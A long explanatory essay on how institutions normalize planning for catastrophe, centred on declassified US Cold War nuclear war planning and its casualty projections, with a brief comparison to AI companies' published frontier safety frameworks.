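# How institutions come to plan routinely for outcomes their members consider catastrophic

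## What does it mean to plan routinely for a catastrophe?

Some organizations do careful, scheduled work on outcomes that their members would call catastrophic. The best-documented case is American planning for nuclear war, from the late 1940s to the end of the Cold War. Military officers spent ordinary working days matching bombs to targets, in plans that would have killed at least tens of millions of people if a president had given the order. Since 2023, a related question has come up about companies that develop artificial intelligence, because several of them publish policies on the catastrophes their products might cause while continuing to build those products.

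In *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (2020), the sociologist Lynn Eden, who had interviewed nuclear planners toward the end of the Cold War, asks what it is about organizations that lets "dedicated, hard-working, and generally good people" prepare something that would bring calamity on an incomprehensible scale. The question would be much easier to answer if the planners had been cruel or stupid, but Eden assumes they were not. One government official told her in 1988 that reading the war plans had been so overwhelming that it was hard to work at all for the first couple of weeks. The official wanted to shake colleagues and ask whether they were out of their minds, but went on working after those weeks passed.

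### Limiting a disaster, threatening one, risking one

People use "planning for catastrophe" to mean at least three activities that have little in common morally, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

The most familiar kind of catastrophe planning is preparing to limit a disaster that may come anyway. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US government expanded its research and rehearsals for emergencies, including pandemics. One week before Donald Trump took office in January 2017, officials from the outgoing and incoming administrations rehearsed a pandemic scenario, and the incoming team heard that it might run short of ventilators and antiviral drugs. Planning for a pandemic could not cause one, and the better people used the plan, the fewer would die.

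Nuclear war planners, by contrast, prepare to cause the disaster, in the hope that being ready to cause it will prevent it. Eden points out that an enemy government may respond to threats, whereas a virus does not. Officers write detailed plans to destroy that government's forces so that it will see what awaits it and hold back. According to Eden, developing such plans makes sense only if nobody ever carries them out, since doing so would almost certainly destroy everyone concerned.

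An organization can also accept some risk of disaster in pursuit of something else, such as a product, a discovery or a launch. The US space agency NASA flew its shuttle for years with a known weakness in the rubber seals of the booster rockets. Engineers kept making repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. No one at NASA had wanted an explosion or threatened anyone with one. Companies that build powerful AI also belong in this group if their product is as dangerous as some of their own staff believe, because they aim to build a capable and profitable model, and a catastrophe would be a by-product.

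These activities differ in how people can tell whether the work is going well. Emergency planners find out whether their plans help when a flood or epidemic arrives. People who threaten a disaster, or gamble on avoiding one, can mostly point only to years without a disaster. Those years are poor evidence, because both a sound policy and a lucky bad one would produce them.

The same institution may do several of these things at once. While American officers were writing plans to attack the Soviet Union, American schoolchildren were diving under their desks in civil defense drills. An AI company's safety policy is likewise a plan to limit harm that the company's own project makes possible. Much of the disagreement about such a company is over whether to judge it by the policy or by the project.

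### Normalization

Sociologists and management scholars call what happened to Eden's official after the first couple of weeks normalization. It is the process by which an organization comes to treat as routine something its members would find alarming if they met it for the first time. Ashforth and Kreiner (2002), in *Normalizing emotion in organizations*, similarly define it as "institutionalized processes by which extraordinary situations are rendered seemingly ordinary." Repeated exposure is one of the means they list. Another is standardized procedure, which gives people a sense of control and keeps them moving from one step to the next.

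The term is wider than Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" because it can apply to organizations that follow their own rules. Vaughan, also a sociologist, drew her concept from the *Challenger* case. It describes how people gradually depart from a standard by accepting warning signs as normal when no disaster follows. Nuclear planners, by contrast, mostly followed their instructions, which included written guidance from the president, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services).

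How would one recognize a case? Three signs have to be present together.

People in an organization that plans routinely for a catastrophe have a fair idea of what would happen, and could not plead ignorance afterwards. This was true of nuclear weapons very early. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) argue that those who first pursued them understood from the beginning that doing so could end in catastrophe, and cite a memorandum on the unfinished atomic bomb that Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote for President Truman in April 1945. In 1952, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, concluded that large-scale use of such weapons against cities by both sides "would not fall short of national suicide", and their briefings reached Truman.

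It is harder to establish that the members judge the outcome terrible, because this depends on what they privately thought and because the people who were horrified may not be the people who planned. Truman told his defense chiefs in 1948 that the atomic bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to wipe out women, children and the unarmed. But Truman did not draw up target lists. Eden reports that Air Force leaders, who were closer to that work, generally believed for most of the Cold War that a nuclear war could be won in some meaningful sense. An officer who believed that may have been badly wrong, but he is a weaker example of normalization than the official who thought the plans insane and kept working on them. The people who do the planning, or at least those who approve it, must themselves judge the outcome terrible.

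The planning follows ordinary procedure, with deadlines, forms, performance reviews and a budget year. The first American general war plan was numbered 62 after the fiscal year, and almost every year staff historians at the command responsible wrote an account of how the latest edition was prepared.

If the members do not know the outcome, they are acting in ignorance. If they know it and do not mind it, they are believers, and their belief needs explaining. If they know it and dread it, but decide under the pressure of a crisis, routine does not explain their choice.

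Routine planning for a catastrophe can be valuable. In July 2004, Louisiana officials took part in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which they worked out how to turn the two-way roads around New Orleans into one-way routes north. They used the plan just before Katrina struck a little over a year later, and Eden describes it as highly successful, though other parts of the exercise worked less well. The officials were right to think calmly and in detail about a flooded city. In the 2020 pandemic, the problem was too little routine. The White House had dismantled the unit responsible for preparing, and much of the earlier planning was wasted.

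Research on how organizations train newcomers supports the same caution. The journal article *Normalization* (2025) examines recruits who learn to dispose of bombs, slaughter animals or work in polar research stations, and concludes that the process is largely the same whether the goals are socially desirable or undesirable. Bomb disposal officers, for example, have to get used to bombs to do their job. So the signs identify a pattern but don't show whether it does harm. It does harm when habit stops people from noticing, or from acting on, something they would have objected to in their first week.

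### Deterrence and the American war plan

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response the attacker would not accept. It was the official purpose of the American nuclear arsenal, and most of the people involved seem to have believed in it. The historian William Burr writes in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020) that those who controlled the weapons meant them to deter attack on the United States and its allies, and knew that using them could destroy every party to the conflict.

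Deterrence requires detailed planning, down to which aircraft goes where and when, because an empty threat is thought to deter nobody. The plan is also meant to get the best military and political result available if the threat fails and the president orders an attack. The people involved can find these two purposes hard to tell apart. The goal of deterrence also leaves open how big the threat needs to be. General Curtis LeMay argued in the 1950s that the fear of losing cities was only the popular idea of deterrence. He said the ability to destroy their nuclear forces was what deterred professional soldiers, and for that he wanted an immediate attack on 954 targets.

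LeMay was then the head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that held the long-range bombers and, later, the land-based missiles. Its headquarters were at Offutt Air Force Base, next to Omaha, Nebraska. In 1960 the government set up an office there, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS), to write one nuclear war plan for all the armed services. The Navy, Army, Marines and NATO allies sent officers, but SAC people filled most of the posts, and SAC's commander was also the director of the JSTPS.

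The staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US plan for general nuclear war from 1960 until after the Cold War. In *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the first edition, SIOP-62, provided for "the optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces" in the initial attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. "Optimum" is a word from engineering and logistics, and a manager could describe the use of delivery trucks in the same terms.

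### AI companies and their frameworks

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier safety framework is a policy such a company publishes on how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The research organization METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which describes the purpose as keeping risk "at an acceptable level". Most of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must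 strengthen its safeguards or stop. The policies change quickly, and METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.4. They are also no longer purely voluntary, since California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies still design their own risk practices under the Californian law, while government bodies gain powers to check what the companies claim about them.

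### Why most of the evidence is American

Almost everything historians know in detail about how an institution planned a nuclear war concerns the United States. This is mainly because the US Freedom of Information Act lets members of the public request secret records and appeal when an agency refuses, and a few people have spent decades doing so.

Getting records of this planning declassified is slow. In the 1990s the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, requested SAC's internal histories of the first two SIOPs, and the Pentagon withheld the most interesting parts. In *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, Burr (2007) describes how a new request under a different procedure, and then an appeal, led to a substantial release. A further appeal, to a panel drawn from several agencies, brought out more in 2009, but the panel still withheld the total number of aiming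 points in the second plan, which was by then more than forty-five years old. Burr also noted that the government had never declassified a SIOP itself. Scholars have histories of the planning, along with briefings, memoranda and interviews.

Other countries offer far less. France has no freedom-of-information law of this kind and was for decades among the hardest nuclear-armed democracies to study, according to an article that Salisbury CND (2022) reposted, although French officials have released thousands of documents since October 2021. Russia's archives on nuclear war planning are closed, and Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives* calls their opening extremely unlikely. The Warsaw Pact's 1964 plan for war in Europe was only the second Soviet-bloc war plan to become public, according to Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe*. It came from an archive in Prague,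 and the first, from 1951, came from one in Poland.

Historians rely on interviews for the Soviet side. A Pentagon contractor questioned former senior defense officials as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the results in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. One general recalled a 1972 exercise at which the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev heard what an American attack would do. When officers then asked him to push a button, he trembled and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. The interviews portray leaders who recognized that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and supported the preparations for fighting one anyway. This is some reason to think the puzzle is not unique to Americans. But these are memories, some of them of events two decades old, from men whose side had just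 lost, and the contractor's own analysts warned that such memories are selective.

Eden (2015) observed in *No room for make-believe* that scholars know quite a lot about the American plans but much less about how officers understood what would follow if anyone used them. Written plans survive better than evidence of what planners thought, and the evidence is thinnest on the most important sign of normalization, whether the planners themselves judged the outcome terrible. Staff at AI companies talk about their fears in public more freely than any SAC officer could have, but the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private firms, so outsiders depend on what a company publishes, what its employees choose to reveal and what a handful of new laws require it to disclose.

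## How many deaths did American nuclear war plans project?

In November 1958 a staff working for President Eisenhower estimated that a nuclear war would kill about 50 million Americans and 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported to the Kennedy administration that a full attack under the first SIOP would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Daniel Ellsberg, then a Pentagon consultant, later said that the Joint Chiefs had also estimated about 600 million deaths worldwide, but nobody has found the document containing that estimate.

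Eisenhower's staff and the Joint Chiefs counted different things. The staff imagined a war three years in the future that began with a Soviet surprise attack, and estimated the losses on both sides. The Joint Chiefs used the plan then in force and counted only people whom American weapons would kill. Imagined wars and actual plans are easy to confuse. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reports that one researcher took the notes of a 1961 briefing about an imaginary war as evidence of a real plan to strike first.

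The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small secret body set up in 1955, produced most of the imaginary wars. It worked under the National Security Council, where the president meets his senior foreign policy and defense officials. "Net" meant that the staff, led by a general, compared the results for both sides. Studies from the Truman years had examined the effects of American bombing on the Soviet Union but left out any Soviet attack in return. In 1954, a forerunner of the subcommittee examined only the effects of a Soviet attack on the United States. From 1956, the subcommittee had instructions to examine both attacks in detail.

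### The estimates in order

The subcommittee or its forerunner produced all the estimates below except those in the Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961. The declassified summaries include none for 1960.

| Date | War | Projected deaths | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1954 | Soviet bombers attack the US in mid-1957 | 3.1 to 9.6 million Americans in industrial areas | National Security Council |
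| November 1957 | Soviet attack in 1960 | 46 or 85 million Americans, depending on the readiness of air defenses | National Security Council |
| November 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961, US retaliation | 50 million Americans; 196 million in the Soviet bloc, including China, after 30 days | Eisenhower and the council |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, with US forces on alert for 48 hours beforehand | 60 million Americans within a year; 96 million Soviet citizens | National Security Council |
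| June 1961 (Joint Chiefs) | Full US attack under SIOP-62 | 108 million Soviet citizens, 104 million Chinese, 2.6 million Poles | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara; National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy |
| July 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in autumn 1963, US retaliation | 48 to 71 million Americans; 67 million Soviet citizens and 76 million Chinese after one month | Kennedy and the council |
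| August 1962 | War in Vietnam grows into general war in 1965 | Millions on each side | Kennedy and the council |
| August 1963 | A war in each year from 1964 to 1968 | 93 to 134 million Americans if the Soviet Union strikes first; about 140 million Soviet citizens | Kennedy and the council |

The 1954 analysts assumed a fairly small Soviet stockpile and about 1,000 bombers, whose crews would have had little chance of returning. They thought that evacuating the cities would cut the deaths from a high-altitude attack from 9.6 million to 4.4 million. (The Archive gives the figures for a low-altitude attack the other way round, 3.1 million without evacuation and 5.1 million with it, which may be a slip.)

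The hydrogen bomb, which could destroy a large city and everything around it, entered the arsenals in the mid-1950s. Burr (2023) writes that deaths in the scores of millions then became certain in a nuclear war. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did not believe the figures when he first heard them in 1955 and needed a second briefing. At about that time WSEG, a Pentagon group that evaluated weapons, briefed Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on what the American atomic offensives would do. It projected 77 million casualties in the Soviet bloc, including 60 million deaths. It had been told to assume that the bombers reached their targets. The analysts also wanted to know whether losses on that scale would break the Soviet will to fight, so they consulted Max Millikan of MIT, who consulted eight more people.

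The subcommittee's 1957 war scenario began with nuclear devices exploding in New York and Washington, where Soviet agents had hidden them. The explosions gave SAC enough warning to launch its alert force. In one version of the American response, 720 bombers and 47 missiles attacked military targets, including 74 government control centers. SAC did not target the population as such, and the staff described the blast and heat damage around those targets as a "bonus". The Archive objects that this damage was not accidental, because nuclear weapons produce blast and heat.

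For the 1958 report, Eisenhower told the staff to add cities to the attack. It now covered every city in the bloc with more than 25,000 people, and Moscow alone was to receive 100 megatons, equal to 100 million tons of TNT. The report projected that about 71 million people would die immediately and that the total would reach 196 million by the thirtieth day, roughly a fifth of the bloc's 952 million inhabitants. In the United States, 553 Soviet weapons would start fires that burned 169,000 square miles, and lethal radiation would cover half the country at its greatest extent. In the 1959 report, radiation caused an even larger share of the deaths, over half on both sides.

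The Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961 is the most important source here because its figures come from the SIOP itself. The Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state advising Kennedy, had sent the White House questions about war plans. The Joint Chiefs wrote the answers for Bundy to use. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, published the figures after the government released the report for a conference in 2011. A full attack would hit 295 Soviet cities. An attack by only the forces on alert would hit 199 cities and kill about 80 million Soviet citizens. Acheson had also asked how much of the Soviet nuclear force an American first strike would destroy. The Joint Chiefs answered that it would severely damage 42 percent of that force, which would leave the Soviet Union with plenty of weapons to strike the United States.

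This report puts Soviet deaths at 54 percent of the population, but 108 million out of 217 million is just under 50 percent. The other percentages are consistent, since 16 percent of 650 million Chinese is 104 million and 37 percent of the Soviet population is about 80 million. Burr's 2023 survey gives "some 50 percent" instead. If the 54 percent was right and the death total wrong, the plan would have killed about 117 million Soviet citizens, nine million more than historians quote.

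The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), a preliminary table from February 1962, includes deaths among America's allies. It projected that 75 million Americans, 115 million West Europeans and 65 million Soviet citizens would die in a war that began with a Soviet first strike and spread to cities as well as military targets. Fifteen minutes of warning would save nobody in the West but would add ten million Soviet deaths, presumably because more American bombers would get off the ground.

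### From a "balance of strength" to a "stalemate"

In 1958 the subcommittee projected 50 million American deaths and still concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States." It based this conclusion on a comparison of the nuclear forces and industry each side would have left. It calculated that the American attack would cut Soviet national output by 75 percent in the following year and "virtually eliminate" the Soviet Union as a world power.

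Official policy used the word "prevail" in much the same way. To prevail, the United States had to "survive as a nation" while its enemies lost the will and ability to fight. This definition set no limit on American deaths. In October 1959 the subcommittee's staff finished a study for Eisenhower on which targets to attack, and it became the starting point for SIOP-62. The staff favored attacking a mixture of military targets and cities. They projected that the attack would cause casualties of more than 35 percent in the Soviet Union and 15 percent in China, and that the United States could then "ultimately prevail". At the population figures the Joint Chiefs used in 1961, those percentages come to more than 170 million people. But the staff warned that once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles as well as bombers, American survival "might be doubtful".

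Even before that, not every briefing had been so hopeful. In 1957 the staff told the National Security Council that any of the attacks they had studied would leave the country's survival in doubt, according to a record of the meeting in an online collection of ICAAD, a human rights organization.

Year after year, these studies led to recommendations for what to buy, so an official could take them entirely seriously and respond with a budget request. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for Admiral Radford* (1956), staff officers advised the chairman to read the first ten pages of that year's report and wrote that they were "again impressed with the urgency of major technological improvement" in air defense. The 1957 report called for fallout shelters, missile defenses and hardened missile sites, and later reports repeated such recommendations.

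In 1962 the subcommittee still thought the net balance would favor the United States, whichever side struck first. That year, however, McNamara advised Kennedy against Air Force proposals for a force that could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because 100 Soviet missiles would survive and could kill roughly 50 million Americans. He considered that damage unacceptable, and Kennedy let the recommendation stand.

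A year later the subcommittee adopted a view similar to McNamara's. For the *Oral Report* (1963), the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's staff simulated wars in each year from 1964 to 1968. If the Soviet Union struck first, projected American deaths rose from 93 million in the earliest war to 134 million in the last. Soviet deaths stayed near 140 million because the staff held damage to Soviet cities at the level that existing targeting policy aimed for.

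In the 1964 war, striking first cut the explosive power landing on the United States by about three quarters, from 2,584 megatons to 662. It cut American deaths by only a third, to 63 million, because the Soviet side fired its remaining weapons at cities. The staff then tested a case in which the United States had nearly everything it could want by 1968. American missiles destroyed all but 1 or 2 percent of the Soviet missiles whose location was known, air defenses stopped 95 percent of the weapons that aircraft carried, 23 cities had missile defenses, and 34 million people had blast shelters. The projected toll was still 51 million American deaths.

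The staff concluded that neither country could come through a full exchange "without suffering very severe damage and high casualties". After the briefing in September 1963, Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

Some of this change came from the assignment. The 1963 directive told the staff to emphasize damage to the United States, and by that standard the results were dreadful. But the staff also found that the United States would have the larger remaining nuclear force in every case, and that more Soviet citizens than Americans would die. A staff writing in 1958 might well have concluded from the same results that the balance of strength again favored the United States. The 1963 staff kept up the older habit in one respect, arguing that current types of weapons could not reduce casualties "to an acceptable level" and that the country therefore needed new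 ones.

These projections were also much less certain than they look. The subcommittee projected that a Soviet first strike in 1964 would kill 93 million Americans and that American retaliation would kill about 140 million Soviets. A 1967 interagency report that Burr describes put the numbers for the same year at 48 million and 77 million. The studies made different assumptions, which probably changed the projected deaths by about a factor of two.

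In November 1963 the subcommittee's staff finished a study of how to end a nuclear war. Colonel William Smith, who read a late draft for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought some readers might object that it "makes the unreal seem possible".

### Ellsberg's question

In the spring of 1961, Ellsberg was a RAND employee on loan to McNamara's office, looking for leverage to get the Joint Chiefs to change their war plan. Air Force planners he worked with were convinced that nobody had ever calculated how many people the plan would kill. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls drafting a question about the death toll that he expected the Joint Chiefs to be unable to answer. They would look foolish if they admitted this, and any number they improvised would probably be absurdly low, which he could demonstrate. He asked only about deaths in the Soviet Union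 and China, so that they could not ask for more time to calculate deaths in Albania.

The question was, if the plans for general war went ahead, "how many people will be killed in the Soviet Union and China?" Ellsberg had meant it to go out under McNamara's name, but the White House took it up, and his friend Robert Komer, an aide there, sent it under Kennedy's name.

About a week later Komer showed Ellsberg the answer, a graph on a single sheet marked for the president's eyes only. A straight line rose from 275 million deaths within hours of the attack to 325 million after six months, as more people died of injuries and fallout. That morning Ellsberg drafted a second question, about deaths in every affected country, and a table came back in another week or so. It added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe and possibly 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind. At least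 another 100 million people would die in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc, such as Austria, Afghanistan and India. Fallout from bombs on the submarine pens at Leningrad would wipe out Finland. Ellsberg puts the total at roughly 600 million, excluding anyone Soviet weapons might kill in reply.

He remembers thinking that the piece of paper should not exist. He was also struck that the Joint Chiefs had answered so promptly and without embarrassment.

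Burr calls the documentary record for these figures "elusive". He adds that important Pentagon files from the early 1960s remain unprocessed at the National Archives, so the document may still be found. For now, Ellsberg's account has to be compared with the Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961, written within weeks or months of the answers he describes.

The two are closer than they first appear. Burr compares the report's 212 million with Ellsberg's 600 million, but the 212 million covers only the Soviet Union and China. Ellsberg's own figure for those countries was 275 to 325 million, so the real gap is somewhere between 63 and 113 million. (Burr's article originally used the 275 million and a correction replaced it with 600 million, which made the comparison worse.)

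Several things might explain the rest of the difference. Deaths accumulate, as the 1958 estimate shows, so a study that covered a shorter period would produce a lower number. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Ellsberg's figure for the first hours is already higher than the Joint Chiefs' total. The two calculations may have treated fallout differently or assumed different forces. Ellsberg says that until 1961 SAC's planners had left out of their calculations more than a thousand fighter-bombers based around the Soviet Union and China, each carrying a hydrogen bomb. He may also have misremembered. His account was consistent, since he had redrawn the graph for a reporter some years earlier and given the same 600 million, according to The Vindicator's *Source of Pentagon Papers calls for more leaks*, but both versions come from him alone.

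Ellsberg's figure for Eastern Europe is the hardest to accept, because it would mean that almost all of the roughly 100 million people in the Soviet Union's European allies died. The Joint Chiefs projected 2.6 million deaths in Poland, which then had about 30 million people. Fallout from strikes on the Soviet Union could have pushed Poland's toll far higher, but someone on the Joint Staff, or someone recalling the figure later, probably rounded it up a good deal.

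Ellsberg's testimony is the only evidence that the Joint Chiefs gave the White House a forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths among satellites, allies and neutrals. But the declassified report alone establishes that the plan would have killed over 200 million people, and that the military supplied that figure when asked, in an ordinary staff paper. The conclusion about normalization is the same whether the true total was 212 million or 600 million.

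The subcommittee had for years been adding up the projected deaths from attacks of similar size, but by Ellsberg's account, his Air Force colleagues believed that nobody had done so. If he remembered correctly, officers could work on the war plan without knowing that such totals existed.

### Who was allowed to know

Few people had any chance of learning about these projections. Only three copies were made of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's report (1958), according to its title page. Even regular members of the subcommittee, including the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, did not know about the special targeting study of 1959. Newspapers mentioned the subcommittee only once in its early years, when a deputy director died in a plane crash in 1956, and they did not explain what it did. Kennedy told those at the July 1961 briefing to keep even the meeting secret. *Look* magazine mentioned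 it that November, and far fewer people attended the next one.

Historians learned of the subcommittee only in the 1980s and 1990s, as presidential libraries began to release papers about it. The National Security Archive then spent more than twelve years obtaining summaries of the reports. Some of the Archive's requests dated back to 1993, and it filed at least five appeals, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms*. No complete report had come out by 2014.

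The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) attributes the secrecy to the scale of the projected deaths. That is plausible, but it is probably not the only reason, because the reports also contained assumptions about alert rates, warning times and the total megatonnage each side would deliver, which any government would have wanted to hide from an enemy.

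Some estimates reached the public in the 1970s through Congress, whose Office of Technology Assessment summarized the executive branch's calculations in an appendix, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. The full version stayed secret. By then the comparison had reversed, and one set of official estimates projected fewer Soviet than American deaths, mainly because the Soviet Union had larger warheads and more of its people lived in the countryside.

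Almost no government estimates are available for the 1980s and later. According to Burr, the Defense Department has refused to release even some estimates from the 1960s and 1970s, and it is not clear whether the government still makes them. Outsiders eventually began making their own. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986) presented their Princeton model in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* as the first means of calculating such deaths outside government, where this work was mostly classified. Their paper appeared about three decades after the subcommittee began.

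## How did a planning staff arrive at such a plan?

The officers who wrote SIOP-62 received goals, stated as probabilities of damage to bases and buildings, and worked out which weapons would meet them, so they never had to decide how many people to kill. The goals came from a study President Eisenhower had asked for in 1958.

### The "optimum mix"

On November 20, 1958, the National Security Council heard the report that projected 196 million deaths in the Soviet bloc, according to a record of the meeting at the National Security Archive. Eisenhower also discussed nuclear targeting with his national security adviser, Gordon Gray, according to a note dated November 22 and listed in the State Department's *National Security Policy*. Eisenhower wanted to know what an American retaliatory attack should target, and the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's staff, under Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey,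 was assigned to find out.

Hickey's staff favored a mixture of military targets and cities, which it called the "optimum mix." The Joint Chiefs of Staff later told President Kennedy that the staff had found "certain shortcomings" in attacking either kind of target alone and no major limitations in the mix. The staff also had instructions to find the minimum number of targets that the United States must be able to destroy to prevail. Choosing either kind alone would have shortened the list considerably. The mix kept both, so it suited officers who shared LeMay's view of deterrence as well as people who believed in the threat to cities.

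The study also introduced "assurance of delivery," the measure that caused most of the later trouble. It was the probability that a weapon would reach its bomb release line, the point where an aircraft drops its bomb. Hickey's staff calculated that the forces already planned for 1963 could achieve an assurance of 75 to 90 percent on each target, and concluded that this should be enough to deter a general war. The standard therefore matched the forces the country already expected to have. On February 12, 1960, Eisenhower approved the optimum mix with a minimum assurance of 75 percent but no maximum.

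### Why the job went to SAC

Until 1960 the commander of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific each planned their own nuclear attacks, then met at conferences to compare them. This arrangement had become unmanageable because even fighter-bombers could now carry weapons in the megaton range. A March 1960 analysis of these plans showed that SAC intended to strike about half the targets and the other commanders the rest. More than one commander was often interested in the same target.

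Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last defense secretary, held fifteen meetings with the Joint Chiefs on the subject before taking it to the president. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he calls the existing arrangements "cumbersome and expensive in nuclear raw materials" and concludes that "management is bad." So the SIOP began partly as a way to conserve bombs. Gates wanted SAC to write the plan because it had the computers and the trained staff.

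Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, agreed that there should be one plan but wanted the Joint Chiefs' own staff in Washington to write it. He argued this with Eisenhower for two hours in August 1960. Burke's notes, in the State Department's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, show that he predicted "completely different target lists" depending on who drew them up. Gates expected a short list, but Burke told the president he suspected they would get something else. He also warned that if the Joint Chiefs could not write the plan themselves, they would have great difficulty checking it, especially in a hurry. Eisenhower thought who wrote the plan was "merely a procedural problem." He said he wanted only a plan for the first strike, the first 24 hours.

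Gates ordered the creation of the JSTPS on August 16. An official account by STRATCOM, SAC's successor, describes this as a compromise, because the new staff would write plans but control no forces. General Thomas Power, the SAC commander, became its director. He was to settle any disagreement among the services himself and report it to the Joint Chiefs when he submitted the finished plan. In a transcript at the National Security Archive, Burke told the secretary of the Navy that he expected the disagreements to reach the Joint Chiefs months later, split them, go up to the defense secretary, and "be settled in favor of SAC."

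The instructions themselves were brief. Gates, in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*, enclosed a draft of the policy for Eisenhower's staff secretary to read before the August meeting. Planners were to achieve:

- a 90 percent probability of severe damage to military targets directly related to the delivery of nuclear weapons;
- a 90 percent probability of severe damage to major military and government control centers;
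- a 90 percent probability of severe damage to half the industrial floor space in major urban areas;
- at least 75 percent assurance of delivering the necessary weapons.

They were to do this by attacking "a minimum list of targets."

### From 80,000 places to 1,043 aiming points

The JSTPS had about four months to produce the plan. It started from the Bombing Encyclopedia, a catalog of more than 80,000 potential targets, and cut this to 3,729 installations it considered essential to attack.

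SAC already had two scales for ranking installations. It gave ALFA points to military installations and control centers, and BRAVO points to urban and industrial targets. An optimum mix required a single ranking, which meant deciding how many factories were worth an airfield, but the two scales were not mathematically compatible. The planners invented a third kind of point, OMEGA, to combine them. Burke told his admirals in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that OMEGA points were "an arbitrary judgment" with "no real mathematical validity."

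George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who was Eisenhower's science adviser, reached much the same view after three days of briefings at the JSTPS in early November. The briefers emphasized how objective and mechanized their procedure was. But Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that so many successive steps involved judgment that the points and the machine calculations seemed to be "of very secondary importance." In two important parts of the work, the staff redid the machine's calculation by judgment, in effect discarding its answer. He also noticed that the new plan largely refined and expanded earlier SAC plans. The JSTPS was following Hickey's study, which had followed those plans fairly closely.

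Many of the 3,729 installations stood close together. Planners grouped neighboring ones, such as an air base, a headquarters and some factories, into a "target island." They then looked for a point on the island, called the desired ground zero or DGZ, where one explosion would destroy or disable several installations. According to the declassified SAC history that Burr published, SIOP-62 had 1,043 DGZs, 706 in the Soviet Union and 337 in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that there were 1,060, and an officer's September 1961 summary of a White House paper, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), gives 1,077. The staff kept amending the plan after it took effect, which probably accounts for the differences.

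Grouping targets saved weapons, but the list was still long. It included the "minimum" list, the air defenses that bombers had to destroy on the way in, and "other targets" of value and opportunity. Some of the staff thought it was excessive. Burke said that it was "probably bigger than necessary" and that its size would largely determine how many forces the country bought.

### Assigning the weapons

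In September 1960 the JSTPS policy committee approved ground rules, which Blouin and Ingelido circulated to the Joint Chiefs in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. Under the heading "economical weight of effort", the rules required planners to assign only as many weapons as they needed to reach the desired level of destruction, using realistic probabilities.

The planners began with the alert force, the missiles and aircraft that could leave within minutes of a warning, and gave it the most important targets. They assigned ballistic missiles first, then aircraft at forward bases, then aircraft in the United States. For each ground zero, they added weapons until they reached the assurance they wanted.

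The follow-on force, which needed hours to get ready, came next. Under the ground rules, it was to make attacks on the alert force's targets more reliable and extend the attack to less important targets. Planners could therefore always find a use for a spare bomber. The staff assigned a target to every weapon system due to become operational during the life of the plan. The alert force had 1,004 aircraft and missiles with 1,685 weapons. With fourteen hours' preparation, the total rose to 2,244 aircraft and missiles with 3,267 weapons, or about three weapons for each ground zero.

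Then the planners had to stop these weapons from destroying one another. A bomber arriving over a target island a minute after another bomb went off would fly into the explosion. The staff timed every flight from a common moment, E-hour, and set routes and arrival times so that aircraft passed at a safe distance from earlier blasts. They also scheduled the first weapons to hit defenses at the edge of Soviet territory, opening corridors through which later aircraft would fly, bombing deeper targets as they went. The staff recorded the results on a "strike timing sheet" for each bomber or missile, and Burr concludes that the SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets.

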